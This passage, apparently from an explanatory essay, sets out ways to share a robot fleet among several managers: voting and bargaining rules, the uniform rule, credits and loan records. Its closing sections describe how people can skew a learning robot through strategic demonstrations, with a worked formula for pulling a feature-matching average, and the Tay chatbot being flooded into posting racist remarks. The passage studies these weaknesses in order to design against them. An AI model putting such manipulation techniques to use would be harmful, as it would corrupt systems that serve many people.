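| Equal-weight sum, least favourite at 0 | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Nash product, teams' own scales | Tied 1st | 3rd | Tied 1st |
| Nash product, project scientist's scales | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

These pairs took the top three places under all nine rules, and pair 31 came first outright under seven of them. The analysts had left out majority voting because they feared it would produce cycles. When they applied it to the ten leading pairs, there was no cycle and pair 26 won. Five teams ranked pair 26 above pair 31, four ranked it below, and one ranked the two equally.

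The data also contain a case of a losing option changing the order of two others. Adding up the ten teams' ranks gives 75 for pair 29 and 75.5 for pair 26, so pair 29 is narrowly ahead. Pair 10 was well behind both. Without it, pair 26 would have moved up one place with three teams and pair 29 with only two, putting pair 26 ahead by 72.5 to 73. Pair 10's own position under the Nash product depended heavily on scale, since it came 14th on the teams' own scales and fifth on the project scientist's.

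The agreement at the top was partly luck, because NASA had chosen experiments that were compatible with one another. Dyer and Miles also point out that sums and products of the same numbers tend to agree. The choice of rule may matter more for other groups. *Most-concerning derelict objects in LEO* (Laruelle, Silva and Deschamps, 2025) revisits 11 expert teams' rankings of the 50 most worrying pieces of debris in low Earth orbit and finds that different ways of combining the rankings can put different objects at the top.

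The team leaders met on October 22 and 23, 1973. They first discussed what each team needed but found no way to trade one need against another, so they asked to see the analysis. Most then favoured one of the three leading pairs. The leader of the imaging team disliked pair 29 but could accept either of the others. The cosmic ray team had ranked pair 26 only about 17th but had given it a utility of 0.87, and its leader said the team could accept it. The ranking alone would have greatly overstated that team's dissatisfaction.

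The radio science team had given pairs 26 and 31 the same rank and the same utility, 0.6. Its leader now said the team preferred pair 26, and a colleague immediately remarked that the team should have said so in its answers. The group tentatively chose pair 26. Engineers worked through the night to improve it for radio science without spoiling what the other teams liked. The group approved the new version the next morning, and the project manager accepted it as the standard for designing the mission.

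Most of the teams believed they would have chosen the same pair without the formal analysis. Dyer and Miles doubted this because the group had failed to settle on a pair at several earlier opportunities, and because the pair it had been working with for months, which everyone assumed was quite satisfactory, came 28th of 32 when the analysts added up the ranks. This is decent evidence that collecting the preferences helped, but weaker evidence for any particular formula, since most of the formulas favoured pair 31 and the scientists chose pair 26.

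The overnight repair may be the most useful part of the case for a warehouse. Once the managers know that Z is a serious candidate and that restocking would lose out under it, they can look for a change to Z that helps restocking without hurting the others. Applying a scoring rule to a fixed list of plans would not produce this revised plan.

### Nash bargaining at Titan

A companion study tested the Nash product on a narrower question, how close one spacecraft should fly to Titan, Saturn's largest moon. Bonnardeaux, Dolait and Dyer (1976) presented the study as exploratory in *The Use of the Nash Bargaining Model in Trajectory Selection*. Ishikawa (1978) gives the figures in *宇宙船軌道の選定に関する交渉のゲーム*, a Japanese account of the study.

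The researchers measured the utilities of the four teams most sensitive to the route near Titan. A pass that returned no useful data counted as 0 and a team's ideal pass as 1. They then considered ten distances, from 5,000 to 50,000 kilometres. Two of the teams were nearly indifferent, so the conflict was mostly between the other two:

| Pass | Team 1 | Team 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 km | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.180 |
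| 25,000 km | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.315 |
| 40,000 km | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.198 |
| Lottery: 30% chance of 5,000 km, 70% chance of 25,000 km | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.344 |

Nash's theory allows lotteries, and the lottery has the highest product. But it would have been hard to ask scientists to let a random draw determine a spacecraft's route. The researchers instead proposed the best non-random option, the 25,000-kilometre pass, as a reference for the teams' discussion. This lowered the product only slightly, from 0.344 to 0.315, but made a large difference to the teams. Team 1's expected utility rose from 0.58 to 0.75, and team 2's fell from 0.59 to 0.42.

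A warehouse that makes similar decisions every week could avoid this problem by favouring different managers on different occasions, but NASA could not, because it had only one flyby to plan. The problem does not arise in the traffic-plan example, because Z has the highest Nash product even when lotteries are allowed.

Bonnardeaux and colleagues also questioned whether Nash's idea of fairness was the right criterion for designing a mission. The zero point was doubtful too. The model assumed nobody would get any data if the teams failed to agree, but as Dyer and Miles acknowledge, the project manager would have stepped in. He might have imposed a route nobody had considered, or redesigned the mission and dropped some of the teams. Likewise, an idle fleet is the wrong zero point for the warehouse if everyone knows the director would pick a plan by lunchtime.

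### When the commanders expect different things

Harsanyi's argument assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Commanders often don't, and they can't always settle the disagreement in time by checking the facts. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what a machine must do to be Pareto-optimal for principals who have different beliefs as well as different goals. Here, a policy specifies what the machine does after every possible series of observations. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, with each principal judging by their own beliefs.

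Critch proved that any such policy has two features. The machine judges how well an action serves each principal by using that principal's own beliefs. It also changes the principals' weights over time, multiplying each weight by the probability that the principal had given to what the machine went on to observe. If the weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the two principals gave an event probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, then after the event the first principal's share of the total weight is

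*w*₁*p*₁ / (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂).

Suppose the dispatch and restocking managers start with equal weights of 0.5. The dispatch manager thinks there is a 0.8 probability of a rush of orders next week, and the restocking manager thinks it is 0.2. If the rush comes, each manager's weight is multiplied by the probability they gave it. The results are 0.4 and 0.1, which are rescaled to add up to 1, so the new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the rush doesn't come, the new weights are 0.2 and 0.8. When the managers agree on the probability, both weights are multiplied by the same number, so after rescaling they stay the same, as Harsanyi's fixed weights do.

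The formula is the same as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, and the proof uses this. Critch imagines a hidden coin that determines both whose picture of the world is true and whose goals count. A policy that is best for this imaginary world is Pareto-optimal for the real principals. As evidence arrives that one principal's picture is accurate, the machine gives more weight to that principal's goals as well. This happens because the principals have in effect made a bet, not for any moral reason.

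*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the bet with a cake. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. If a robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. No fixed pair of weights can give both of them 27, because fixed weights give the robot no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one.

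Differences in patience raise a similar problem. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concerns principals who discount the future at different rates. To serve them consistently, a machine needs an objective that depends on its history as well as its present situation.

### Should commanders take the bet?

We leave out the returns manager here and assume that a rush doesn't change how much each traffic plan is worth to dispatch or restocking. Under Critch's rule with equal starting weights, the fleet runs X if there is a rush and Y if there isn't. Both managers would agree to this over Z, because dispatch expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 instead of 7, and restocking expects 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.4 instead of 3.

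But dispatch and restocking cannot both be right about the rush. Dispatch gains from the bet only if the true probability of a rush is above one half, and restocking gains only if it is below one third. No single estimate makes the bet better than Z for both, so they both support it only because they disagree about that probability. A director responsible for both departments has no reason to approve the bet and should run Z, or spend an hour looking at the order book.

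Two independent companies, by contrast, are each entitled to act on their own forecasts, and nobody is responsible for their combined result. If they have shared what they know and still disagree, refusing the bet means giving up something both want. Critch's theorem assumes they have reached this point. He notes that this assumption is unrealistic if one side has seen evidence the other hasn't, in which case they may do better to exchange information first.

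The bet also works only if the managers still accept it once the outcome is known. If the rush comes, restocking is left with a plan worth 1 to it and has a reason to back out, because Z was worth 3. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts help only if the principals remain willing to uphold them, and that real principals usually keep some control over the system. A manager who can still cancel orders or withdraw robots can undo the bargain. A manager might also influence the event itself, for instance by offering customers a discount that brings on the rush.

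Losses can also build up. If dispatch wins two more bets at the same odds, its weight rises from 0.8 to 0.94 and then to 0.98. Restocking would then have almost no say because it made three poor forecasts, even though its shelves would need filling as much as before. Setting a minimum weight for each commander would prevent this. It would rule out some bets that both sides wanted, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for keeping everyone in the arrangement.

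Critch himself does not consider Pareto optimality enough. Serving one principal and ignoring the other is also Pareto-optimal, and the theorem does not determine the starting weights. Companies sharing a fleet would have to negotiate those first. They could then reasonably accept shifting weights for commercial decisions with limited stakes, under a contract that lists in advance which events change the weights and relies on a measurement neither side controls. Safety vetoes and emergency powers should be excluded, because a fire officer who wrongly predicted a quiet night still needs to be able to clear the building.

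## Dividing the robots instead of choosing a winner

The warehouse managers must settle on one traffic plan, but they can share the robots. Twelve robots working an eight-hour shift provide 96 robot-hours, which the managers can divide by robot, by time or by area of the floor. They can do this without measuring anyone's utility, because they only need to know how many robots each manager wants. Dispatch wants 3, restocking wants 5 and returns wants 10.

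### Four ways to split twelve robots

Proportional division meets the same fraction of every claim. The managers want 18 robots in total and the fleet has 12, so each manager gets two thirds of their claim, which comes to 2, 3.33 and 6.67 robots.

Max-min division makes the smallest share as large as possible, then the next smallest, without giving anyone more than they claimed. An equal split would give each manager four robots, but Dispatch needs only three, so the other two managers split the spare one and get 4.5 each. When there is a single resource to divide, economists call this the uniform rule, because everyone gets what they claim up to the same cap, which here is 4.5.

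The managers could also split the fleet equally or queue up, with each taking as many of the remaining robots as they want. The last column shows what happens if the returns manager claims 20 robots instead of 10.

| Rule | Dispatch | Restocking | Returns | Returns after claiming 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Queue, with dispatch first and returns last | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
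| Proportional | 2 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 8.57 |
| Uniform | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Proportional division rewards the inflated claim, because returns now accounts for 20 of the 28 robots claimed. Dispatch's share falls to 1.29 robots and restocking's to 2.14, so their managers have good reason to inflate their own claims. If all three managers multiply their true claims by ten, the shares go back to 2, 3.33 and 6.67, but the claims no longer show how many robots anyone needs.

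Under the uniform rule, the returns manager gains nothing by claiming 20 robots, because the cap stays at 4.5. The dispatch manager could get a fourth robot by claiming five, but has no use for it. Restocking and returns would still lose half a robot each because of that false claim, so it makes sense to charge departments for robots they leave idle.

The uniform rule has a different weakness, which is that a department can get more robots by splitting up. If returns splits in two and each half claims five robots, there are four claimants and the cap falls to three. The two halves then get six robots between them, up from 4.5. Splitting gains nothing under proportional division. Proportional division also seems fairer to a department with a lot of work, since the uniform rule meets dispatch's claim in full but less than half of returns' claim. It is a reasonable choice if the controller can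 calculate claims from booked orders, but the uniform rule is safer if the controller has to take the managers' word for what they need.

### Sprumont's theorem

Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved that the uniform rule is the only one that meets three conditions:

- **Efficiency:** when there is too little to go round, nobody gets more than they want, and when there is too much, nobody gets less.
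- **Anonymity:** shares depend on what people want and not on who they are.
- **Strategy-proofness:** nobody can gain by misreporting what they want, whatever the others report.

Each of the other rules in the table fails one condition. The equal split gives dispatch a robot it doesn't want, the queue favours whoever is at the front, and proportional division rewards exaggeration. Sprumont also showed that the result still holds if anonymity is replaced by envy-freeness, which means that nobody prefers another person's share to their own.

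The proof starts with one manager and holds everyone else's reports fixed. If the rule is efficient and strategy-proof, this manager must get the amount they ask for, limited by a floor and a ceiling that their own report cannot change. Anonymity means the same formula sets these limits for everyone. Since the shares must add up to the whole fleet, only one formula works.

The theorem assumes that preferences are single-peaked, meaning each manager has a favourite number of robots and likes a share less the further it falls below that number, or the further it rises above it. Restocking's preferences fit if five robots are best, four are better than three, and six are better than seven.

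This assumption fails when, for example, restocking must move a heavy machine that takes six robots to lift. The uniform rule still gives restocking 4.5 robots, which can't lift the machine and take up space. The restocking manager would be better off with none and could arrange that by falsely claiming to need no robots, so the rule is no longer strategy-proof.

Sharing time can sometimes solve this. Over an eight-hour shift, 4.5 robots provide 36 robot-hours, the same as six robots working for six hours. Restocking could have six robots for the first six hours, while dispatch and returns have three each. For the last two hours, restocking would have none, dispatch would keep its three, and returns would have nine. Each department would get as many robot-hours as it would under the uniform rule. But if moving the machine takes seven hours, this schedule fails, and the managers have to decide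 whether the job is worth taking robots from another department.

The theorem also doesn't account for how much each robot is worth. A fifth robot might save restocking an hour and returns a minute, but the uniform rule would treat them alike. Even so, *School Choice Problems* (2014) summarises a survey which concludes that the uniform rule is probably the most important rule for this kind of problem, because researchers who start from very different requirements almost always arrive at it.

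### Taking turns with the odd robot

Sprumont assumed that people were sharing something perfectly divisible, but robots have to be assigned whole. Dispatch can keep three robots, which leaves nine for restocking and returns. Restocking could have five in the morning shift and four in the afternoon, and returns the reverse, so both would average 4.5.

If mornings are busier for both departments, restocking will always get the odd robot when it is most useful. The managers could fix this by reversing the order each day. If restocking is busiest in the morning and returns in the afternoon, they should keep the original order because it suits both departments.

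Other fractions need longer cycles. Under proportional division, restocking could have four robots in one shift and three in each of the next two, while returns has six in the first shift and seven in each of the others. Dispatch would have two in all three shifts.

### Priority budgets

A fixed rotation assigns the odd robot without considering who needs it today. A priority budget takes need into account by giving each manager credits to bid with. The highest bidder gets the robot, and the credits they spend go back to the group. Researchers call these credits karma, and nobody can buy them with money.

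Suppose restocking and returns have nine credits each. Returns has a rush and bids six, while restocking bids two. Returns gets the robot and pays six credits, which the controller divides equally between them. Returns now has six credits and restocking has 12, so restocking can more easily win when it has a rush. Managers can also bid for several things at once. In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025), users spread their credits over different resources, and everyone who wins a share of a resource pays the lowest winning bid for it.

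*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 400 people recruited online. The participants played in groups of 20 for 50 rounds, starting with nine credits each. In every round, the software paired players anonymously and told each one how many points the resource was worth to them. In one version this was either one or five points, with equal probability, so a player would earn an average of 1.5 points a round if the resource were allocated at random and 2 if it always went to whoever valued it more.

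About 90% of participants did better than they would have under random allocation, and most of the others had stopped bidding actively. The gains fell short of what theory predicted for perfectly rational players, mainly because people bid too much when they had little need. US food banks use a similar system to bid for donated food, which is better evidence than these results that organisations can tolerate such a scheme for years.

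This may work less well with two or three managers, who would know each other and could guess when a rival was short of credits or agree to keep their bids low. Credits are also worth little to a tenant about to leave the warehouse, who might as well spend them all in the last week. Elokda and colleagues recommend the system for sharing that continues indefinitely.

### Satellites with several owners

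Equal claims make less sense when some commanders have paid more than others. Weighted shares give each commander an entitlement, usually based on their contribution. Suppose three tenants paid for 3, 6 and 3 of the 12 robots and now want 3, 5 and 10. The first two can have everything they want, and the third gets its own three robots plus the one the second isn't using. The third tenant would not get more robots by inflating its claim.

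Countries that jointly pay for observation satellites have the same problem. *Exploiting a Common Property Resource Under a Fairness Constraint* (Lemaître, Verfaillie and Bataille, 1999) studies how to choose each day's pictures from a shared satellite. Ideally, each partner would get a share exactly proportional to its funding. But taking one picture can make another impossible, and a picture is worth something only to the partner who asked for it. The paper proposes one method that puts fairness first, one that puts efficiency first, and one that produces a set of compromises.

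This work contributed to Pléiades, a pair of satellites that France, Italy and Spain funded jointly and launched in 2011 and 2012. *Fair Sharing of Earth Observing Satellite Resources* (Lemaître, 2015) describes what happened to the team's advice. Every eight hours, the system has to choose among hundreds of possible images, and each partner assigns weights to the ones it wants. The team proposed dividing the total weight of the images a partner gets by the highest total it could have got with the satellites to itself. A partner then gains nothing by multiplying all its weights by ten, because both totals grow by the same factor.

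The team also proposed an egalitarian rule, which helps whichever partner is furthest below its entitlement. The operators adopted the scoring method but thought this rule favoured the smaller partners too much, so they chose a weighted sum instead. With the entitlements of 25 and 3 that Lemaître uses as an example, raising the larger partner's score by 0.03 counts as much as raising the smaller partner's by 0.25. Lemaître calls this approach questionable because it ignores whether a partner is already doing well or badly.

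The weighted sum is only part of the system. Defence images come first, then civilian ones, with a set number of images in each phase. Entitlements govern the routine work that follows. For defence, the operators added a negotiation where the partners consider a computed best plan and several other good ones. Like the scientists who chose Voyager's route, they wanted to discuss the formula's answer before accepting it.

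Lucet, Benabbou and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Fairness in Multi-User Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling*, measured what fairness costs in simulations where users had unequal weights. One of the simplest methods they tested was weighted round robin. It repeatedly picks the user with the fewest scheduled pictures relative to their weight and schedules that user's most valuable remaining picture, if it fits. These are the average results for two crowded schedules, one with 10 users and one with 50:

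| Method | Total value, 10 users | Worst-off user, 10 users | Total value, 50 users | Worst-off user, 50 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 427 | 0 | 6,846 | 0 |
| Egalitarian | 350 | 2,746 | 5,986 | 239,848 |
| Weighted round robin | 358 | 2,401 | 6,489 | 230,281 |

The worst-off user's score is the value they received divided by their weight. At least one user got nothing under the weighted sum. Round robin lost 16% of the total value with 10 users and 5% with 50. Its score for the worst-off user was fairly close to the egalitarian method's, and it ran in a few hundredths of a second, while the other two methods took about two minutes or more.

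Part of the lost value comes from how the total is calculated. Pictures for large funders count more, so moving a picture to a small funder lowers the total even when the satellite takes just as many pictures. Round robin still looks like a good starting point for a robot fleet, especially since managers can follow what it is doing.

Partners may not want to show a central scheduler all their requests. In *A queue-based approach for fine-tuning the efficiency-fairness tradeoff...* (Krigman, Grinshpoun and Dery, 2026), users coordinate by exchanging messages instead. When a satellite has too many requests, the method sorts them into queues by value and takes some from the lower queues as well as the top one. More queues make the result fairer but less efficient.

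### Guaranteed minimums in human teams

A warehouse could also guarantee every manager a few robots and send the rest wherever they get the most done. With a minimum of two each, six of the twelve robots would remain free to move.

*Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested a minimum share of turns with pairs of people playing Tetris online. An algorithm decided which player got each turn, which lasted for seven falling blocks. It learned from the scores who was playing better, but had to give each player at least 25%, 33% or 50% of the turns, depending on the group. With a 25% minimum, each player got one turn in every four, and the algorithm gave the other two to whoever seemed stronger.

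The study used data from 282 people. Weaker players trusted the system more with a 33% minimum than with a 25% minimum. Their trust was also higher with 50% than with 25%, but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected fairer shares to lower team scores, since the better player would get fewer turns. They found no significant difference, and the median score was higher in the fairer groups. They suggest weaker players may have stopped trying as hard when they got few turns.

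This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for robot fleets. The players shared one score, whereas managers have their own targets. The study used no physical robot and had no group without a minimum share. The three groups also did not differ significantly in how fair they rated the system, and some players thought it was right for the better player to get more turns.

The stronger members of a team may object to equal treatment. In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025), the most capable participants wanted tasks divided in proportion to ability. Participants also didn't seem to notice when the researchers replaced the baseline algorithm with one that scored better on their fairness measure. A warehouse that wants its managers to trust how the robots are divided should probably show them each manager's share and explain the rule behind it.

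### Idle robots and unpaid loans

Fixed shares waste robots when demand changes. If dispatch's truck leaves two hours before the end of the shift, its three robots could stand idle for six robot-hours, about 6% of the fleet's total. Dispatch should lend them out, but its manager may refuse unless assured of getting robots back when the next truck arrives.

Dividing the fleet afresh each day doesn't provide that assurance. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) shows why with an example, adapted here to robots. Three tenants own four robots each. Tenants A and B want eight robots every day. Tenant C wants none on Monday or Tuesday and all 12 on Wednesday. Max-min division gives A and B six each on the first two days, then gives everyone four on Wednesday. Over the three days, A and B get 16 robot-days each and C gets four, although C lent out eight.

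Zahedi and Freeman propose keeping a record of loans. By Wednesday, C has eight credits, and A and B owe four each. C can therefore claim its own four robots plus the eight it is owed, which brings all three tenants to 12 robot-days. This is fair over the three days but leaves A and B with no robots on Wednesday. A warehouse could limit how much a lender can recover in one day, so that repayment never leaves a borrower without robots.

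Keeping such a record also makes the system easier to manipulate. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no anonymous rule can be efficient, strategy-proof and fair to lenders in their sense. Under their own mechanism, nobody can get more robots today by lying today, but a tenant who plans ahead might gain later. That gain may be modest. For a related rule that remembers past shares, *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) proves that lying can increase a user's benefit by at most 50% when there is one resource to divide.

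### Travel and recall

Moving robots between managers takes time. If a robot needs three minutes to cross the building, swapping it every half hour wastes 10% of its time, while swapping it every four hours wastes just over 1%. This is a good reason to rotate the odd robot between shifts instead of several times an hour. *DISPATCH* (2025), a method for assigning tasks to robots, includes travel costs when it balances efficiency against fairness. But its fairness applies to tasks, so it does not ensure that two managers get fair shares.

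The managers could avoid most of this travel by giving each department's robots their own zone. That works well when goods stay in one zone. But returned goods often go back on the shelves, so a returns robot would have to hand them to a restocking robot at the boundary, and one might have to wait for the other.

Distance also limits how quickly a lender can get a robot back. If dispatch needs its robots back within 10 minutes, the controller can lend one for a six-minute job that ends three minutes away, but not for a 15-minute job. The controller should check the job time and the return trip before it lends a robot. Otherwise dispatch will learn not to lend its robots, much as Army units wanted their own drones.

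### When one job needs the whole fleet

A division of robots that is fair on an ordinary day can be a terrible rule in an emergency. Suppose a burst pipe threatens 60 pallets, and each robot can move five an hour. All twelve robots could save the stock in an hour, but Dispatch's three would need four hours.

The warehouse therefore needs someone who can recall every robot, such as the director or a shift manager acting for the director. The safety lead's veto isn't enough, because someone has to send the robots to the pallets. The recall should end when the stock is safe or after a set time, unless the director extends it. If the pallets belonged to one tenant, that tenant could owe the others robot-hours afterwards. If the flood threatened everyone, there would be little reason for anyone to owe hours.

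Public drone fleets need similar arrangements. FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026) reports that police and firefighters in Tucson have started a joint programme whose drones are expected to arrive within two to three minutes. FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026) reports that drones in Sterling Heights, Michigan, launch from three docking stations to help police find fleeing suspects and help firefighters assess calls.

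These reports describe new programmes and don't show which division works best. If each station in Sterling Heights had one drone, a police chase that used all three would leave none for a house fire. The city could keep one drone in reserve, though it would sometimes sit idle while a suspect gets away. Or it could let the police use all three and give a fire dispatcher the power to recall one. Recall makes better use of the drones if one can reach the fire quickly, but a reserve is safer if the chase might take all three to the far side of the city.

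## Learning what commanders want when they gain by exaggerating

The uniform rule gives the returns manager no reason to claim 20 robots instead of 10, but a fleet controller often needs more information than how many robots each manager wants. To plan a day's work, it may have to weigh a late truck against an empty shelf, and most managers would struggle to put a number on that comparison. The controller could instead infer what managers care about from how they run the robots, but managers who know this may change what they do.

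### Helping one person

An assistance game is a model of a robot helping a person whose goals it doesn't know. The person and the robot share one reward, which depends on the person's goals, and the robot has to learn those goals from the person's behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the model in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

Suppose the dispatch manager is the warehouse's only commander and steers a robot slowly past a stack of glassware. The controller can infer that the manager cares more about avoiding breakages than about losing a few seconds. The manager may take a wider path than necessary to make this preference obvious. That is still honest teaching, because a better-informed robot serves the manager better.

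### Helping several people

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend the model to *N* people who share one robot. Each person *i* has a private reward function *R*ᵢ, which assigns a number to every action in every situation. Each person gives the robot one demonstration, *τ*ᵢ, which is a sequence of situations and actions. The robot then has to find a sequence *τ* of its own that maximises

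*W*(*R*₁(*τ*), *R*₂(*τ*), …),

where *R*ᵢ(*τ*) is the total reward that person *i* gets from the robot's behaviour and *W* is a welfare function. The paper uses the sum, which is only one possible choice.

A robot serving one person has the same objective as that person, but a robot serving several tries to maximize their total reward while each person still wants the highest reward for themselves. In the warehouse, plan X has the highest total but is worth only 1 to restocking. The restocking manager would gain from any demonstration, honest or not, that led the controller to choose Y or Z instead. So the game is no longer fully cooperative, and the controller can't assume that demonstrations show what the managers actually want.

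### Gibbard's theorem

Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that this problem is very hard to avoid. He called a procedure straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is at least as good as any other, whatever the other people do. His theorem allows for procedures that use chance. It sets aside strategies that stop being best as soon as someone's preferences change slightly. Every remaining straightforward procedure is a lottery over procedures of two kinds:

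- **Unilateral:** one person chooses from a fixed set of options, which may themselves be lotteries.
- **Duple:** only two outcomes are possible.

Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem by treating demonstrations as votes and the robot's possible trajectories as the candidates.

The warehouse could use either kind, and no manager could gain by lying under either. If the controller picks a manager at random and runs that manager's favourite plan, X has a two-thirds chance of being chosen and Y has one third, so the managers' utilities add up to 15.3 on average. If it draws two of the three plans at random and holds a majority vote between them, X has a two-thirds chance and Z has one third, and the average total is 16.3.

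Fickinger and colleagues consider such procedures unacceptable. That judgment seems too harsh for a traffic plan that the warehouse could change next month. But a random draw would be hard to defend to a department that lost badly, especially if the controller could have found a better compromise by asking how much each plan mattered.

Economists usually get around Gibbard's theorem by limiting the preferences people can have, as Sprumont did, or by letting people pay each other. Fickinger and colleagues argue that neither approach suits their setting, because real tasks produce complicated preferences and their model doesn't include payments. Another hope is that commanders would find it too hard to work out which lie would help them.

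### How to pull an average

It isn't hard when the robot uses a common learning method called feature matching. The method describes each trajectory by a list of features, such as the minutes a robot spends in each part of the building. It assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of these features and that people pursue it imperfectly. It finds the weights that make the demonstrations, taken together, most likely.

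With the best weights, the robot's expected features equal the average of the features in the demonstrations. If *φ*(*τ*) stands for the features of a trajectory, then

expected *φ*(*τ*) = [*φ*(*τ*₁) + *φ*(*τ*₂) + …] / *N*.

Suppose person *i* wants this average to equal a target *t*ᵢ. Rearranging the formula shows what to demonstrate:

*φ*(*τ*ᵢ) = *N* × *t*ᵢ − the sum of everyone else's features.

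If no possible demonstration has those features, the person should get as close as possible.

Suppose the only feature is how many minutes of each hour a robot spends near the docks. Dispatch wants 30, restocking wants 9 and returns wants 21. If they all demonstrate what they want, the average is 20. But if dispatch knows what the others will do, it can calculate 3 × 30 − 9 − 21 = 60 and keep its robot near the docks for the whole hour. The average then rises to 30, which is what dispatch wanted.

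The others can respond in the same way. In their new demonstrations, restocking spends no time near the docks and returns spends only 3 minutes there. The average is now (60 + 0 + 3) / 3 = 21, and nobody can do better by changing their demonstration again. The returns manager wanted 21 minutes and got them by demonstrating 3, so anyone who looked at that demonstration alone would badly misjudge what returns needs.

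For richer tasks, Fickinger and colleagues turn the search for the best lie into a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve quickly. The method finds how often the liar should visit each place, within the robot's physical limits. It assumes that the liar knows how the robot learns and what the other people have demonstrated. Managers who share a floor can see much of this. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice (2026)*, people who label training data act strategically once they understand how a system combines their answers. Keeping the rule secret is therefore unlikely to work for long.

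Sending more demonstrations is another way to shift the average. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within a day, pranksters taught it to post racist remarks by sending it extreme messages in large numbers. A fleet controller that pooled all orders would give a manager who sent 300 orders ten times the influence of one who sent 30. It should average each manager's orders first and then combine those averages.

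### Making demonstrations matter

People have less reason to lie if they have to live with what they demonstrate. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism collegial when people earn a large enough part of their reward through their own actions. Person *i* then chooses a demonstration to maximise

*β* × *R*ᵢ(*τ*ᵢ) + the expected value of *R*ᵢ(*τ*).

The first part is the reward from the demonstration itself, and the second is the reward from what the robot does later. The weight *β* is how much the first matters to the person relative to the second. When *β* is zero, a demonstration matters to the person only through its effect on what the robot does later, and Gibbard's theorem applies in full.

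Fickinger and colleagues prove that if all rewards are whole numbers between 0 and *M*, every procedure is straightforward when *β* > *M*. A false demonstration loses at least one unit of reward, weighted by *β*, and can't gain more than *M* later. This argument works for a one-step task, but over many steps the gains can add up, so *M* has to be the largest possible reward for the whole trajectory.

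If the rewards are not whole numbers, the condition becomes *β* > *M*/*γ*, where *γ* is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. A person who is nearly indifferent between two options loses little by demonstrating the wrong one, so the weight has to be larger.

These conditions are hard to meet. Suppose each manager runs the whole fleet under a traffic plan of their choice for a trial period, and the controller then chooses a plan for everyone. If all days matter equally, *β* is the length of one manager's trial divided by the length of the period that follows. The largest utility in the warehouse is 10 and the smallest gap is 1, so the bound requires each trial to last more than ten times as long as the period that follows.

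The bound is stricter than necessary here. Restocking can gain at most 3 by getting plan Y instead of X, and it loses at least 1 for each day it demonstrates something other than Y. A weight above 3 is enough to keep restocking honest, and a weight above 2 is enough for the others. But with three managers, a weight above 3 still requires more than nine days of trials for every day of automatic running, which defeats the purpose of automating the choice.

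A smaller weight can still help. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people, each with utilities that add up to 1, who choose among three options by plurality vote, with ties broken at random. They call a person's utilities manipulable if that person's best vote depends on how the others vote. Raising *β* from 0 to 1 reduces the share of possible utilities that are manipulable from one third to one ninth.

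To see why, suppose you value the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two people vote for your second and third choices. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average. Voting for your second choice guarantees you 0.4, so lying is better. If *β* = 1, you also get the value of whatever you vote for. Honesty is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so honesty is better. Extending the calculation to other weights gives a manipulable share of 1/(3 + 6*β*). This share falls to 1/63 at *β* = 10, but it never reaches zero, because some people are always nearly indifferent between their first and second choices.

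The researchers also tested a small simulated grid where one person was always honest and the other could lie. Once *β* was above about 100, the second person became honest and the total reward rose significantly. This threshold isn't a ratio of days, because the program weighs the reward from the demonstration against a squared distance between features. But the result shows that modest consequences may not be enough to make someone honest.

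### The bandit apprentice

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a simpler game in an earlier paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. In this "bandit apprentice" game, several people take turns operating one robot by remote control. On each turn, the robot either lets someone choose an action or chooses one itself. It sees what people choose but not how much they value it. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because each action is like an arm to pull.

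The paper shows how longer trials discourage lying. Let *T* be the number of turns each person gets before the robot makes a single choice of its own. Let *R** be the person's highest reward and Δ the gap to the next best. If

*T* > *R** / [(1 − *q*) × Δ],

then anyone who chooses their true favourite in less than a fraction *q* of their turns would do better by always choosing it. The returns manager values plan X at 6 and Z at 5, so ensuring 90% honesty takes more than 6 / (0.1 × 1) = 60 turns.

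It also shows that when a robot learns from several people, its losses can keep growing for as long as it runs, even if they are all honest. With one fully rational person, the robot can watch for a while, copy that person's favourite action and lose nothing from then on. Suppose instead that two managers are choosing where idle robots should wait. One values three places at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle place has the highest total, 0.8, but neither manager ever chooses it, so the robot never learns that it is a good compromise.

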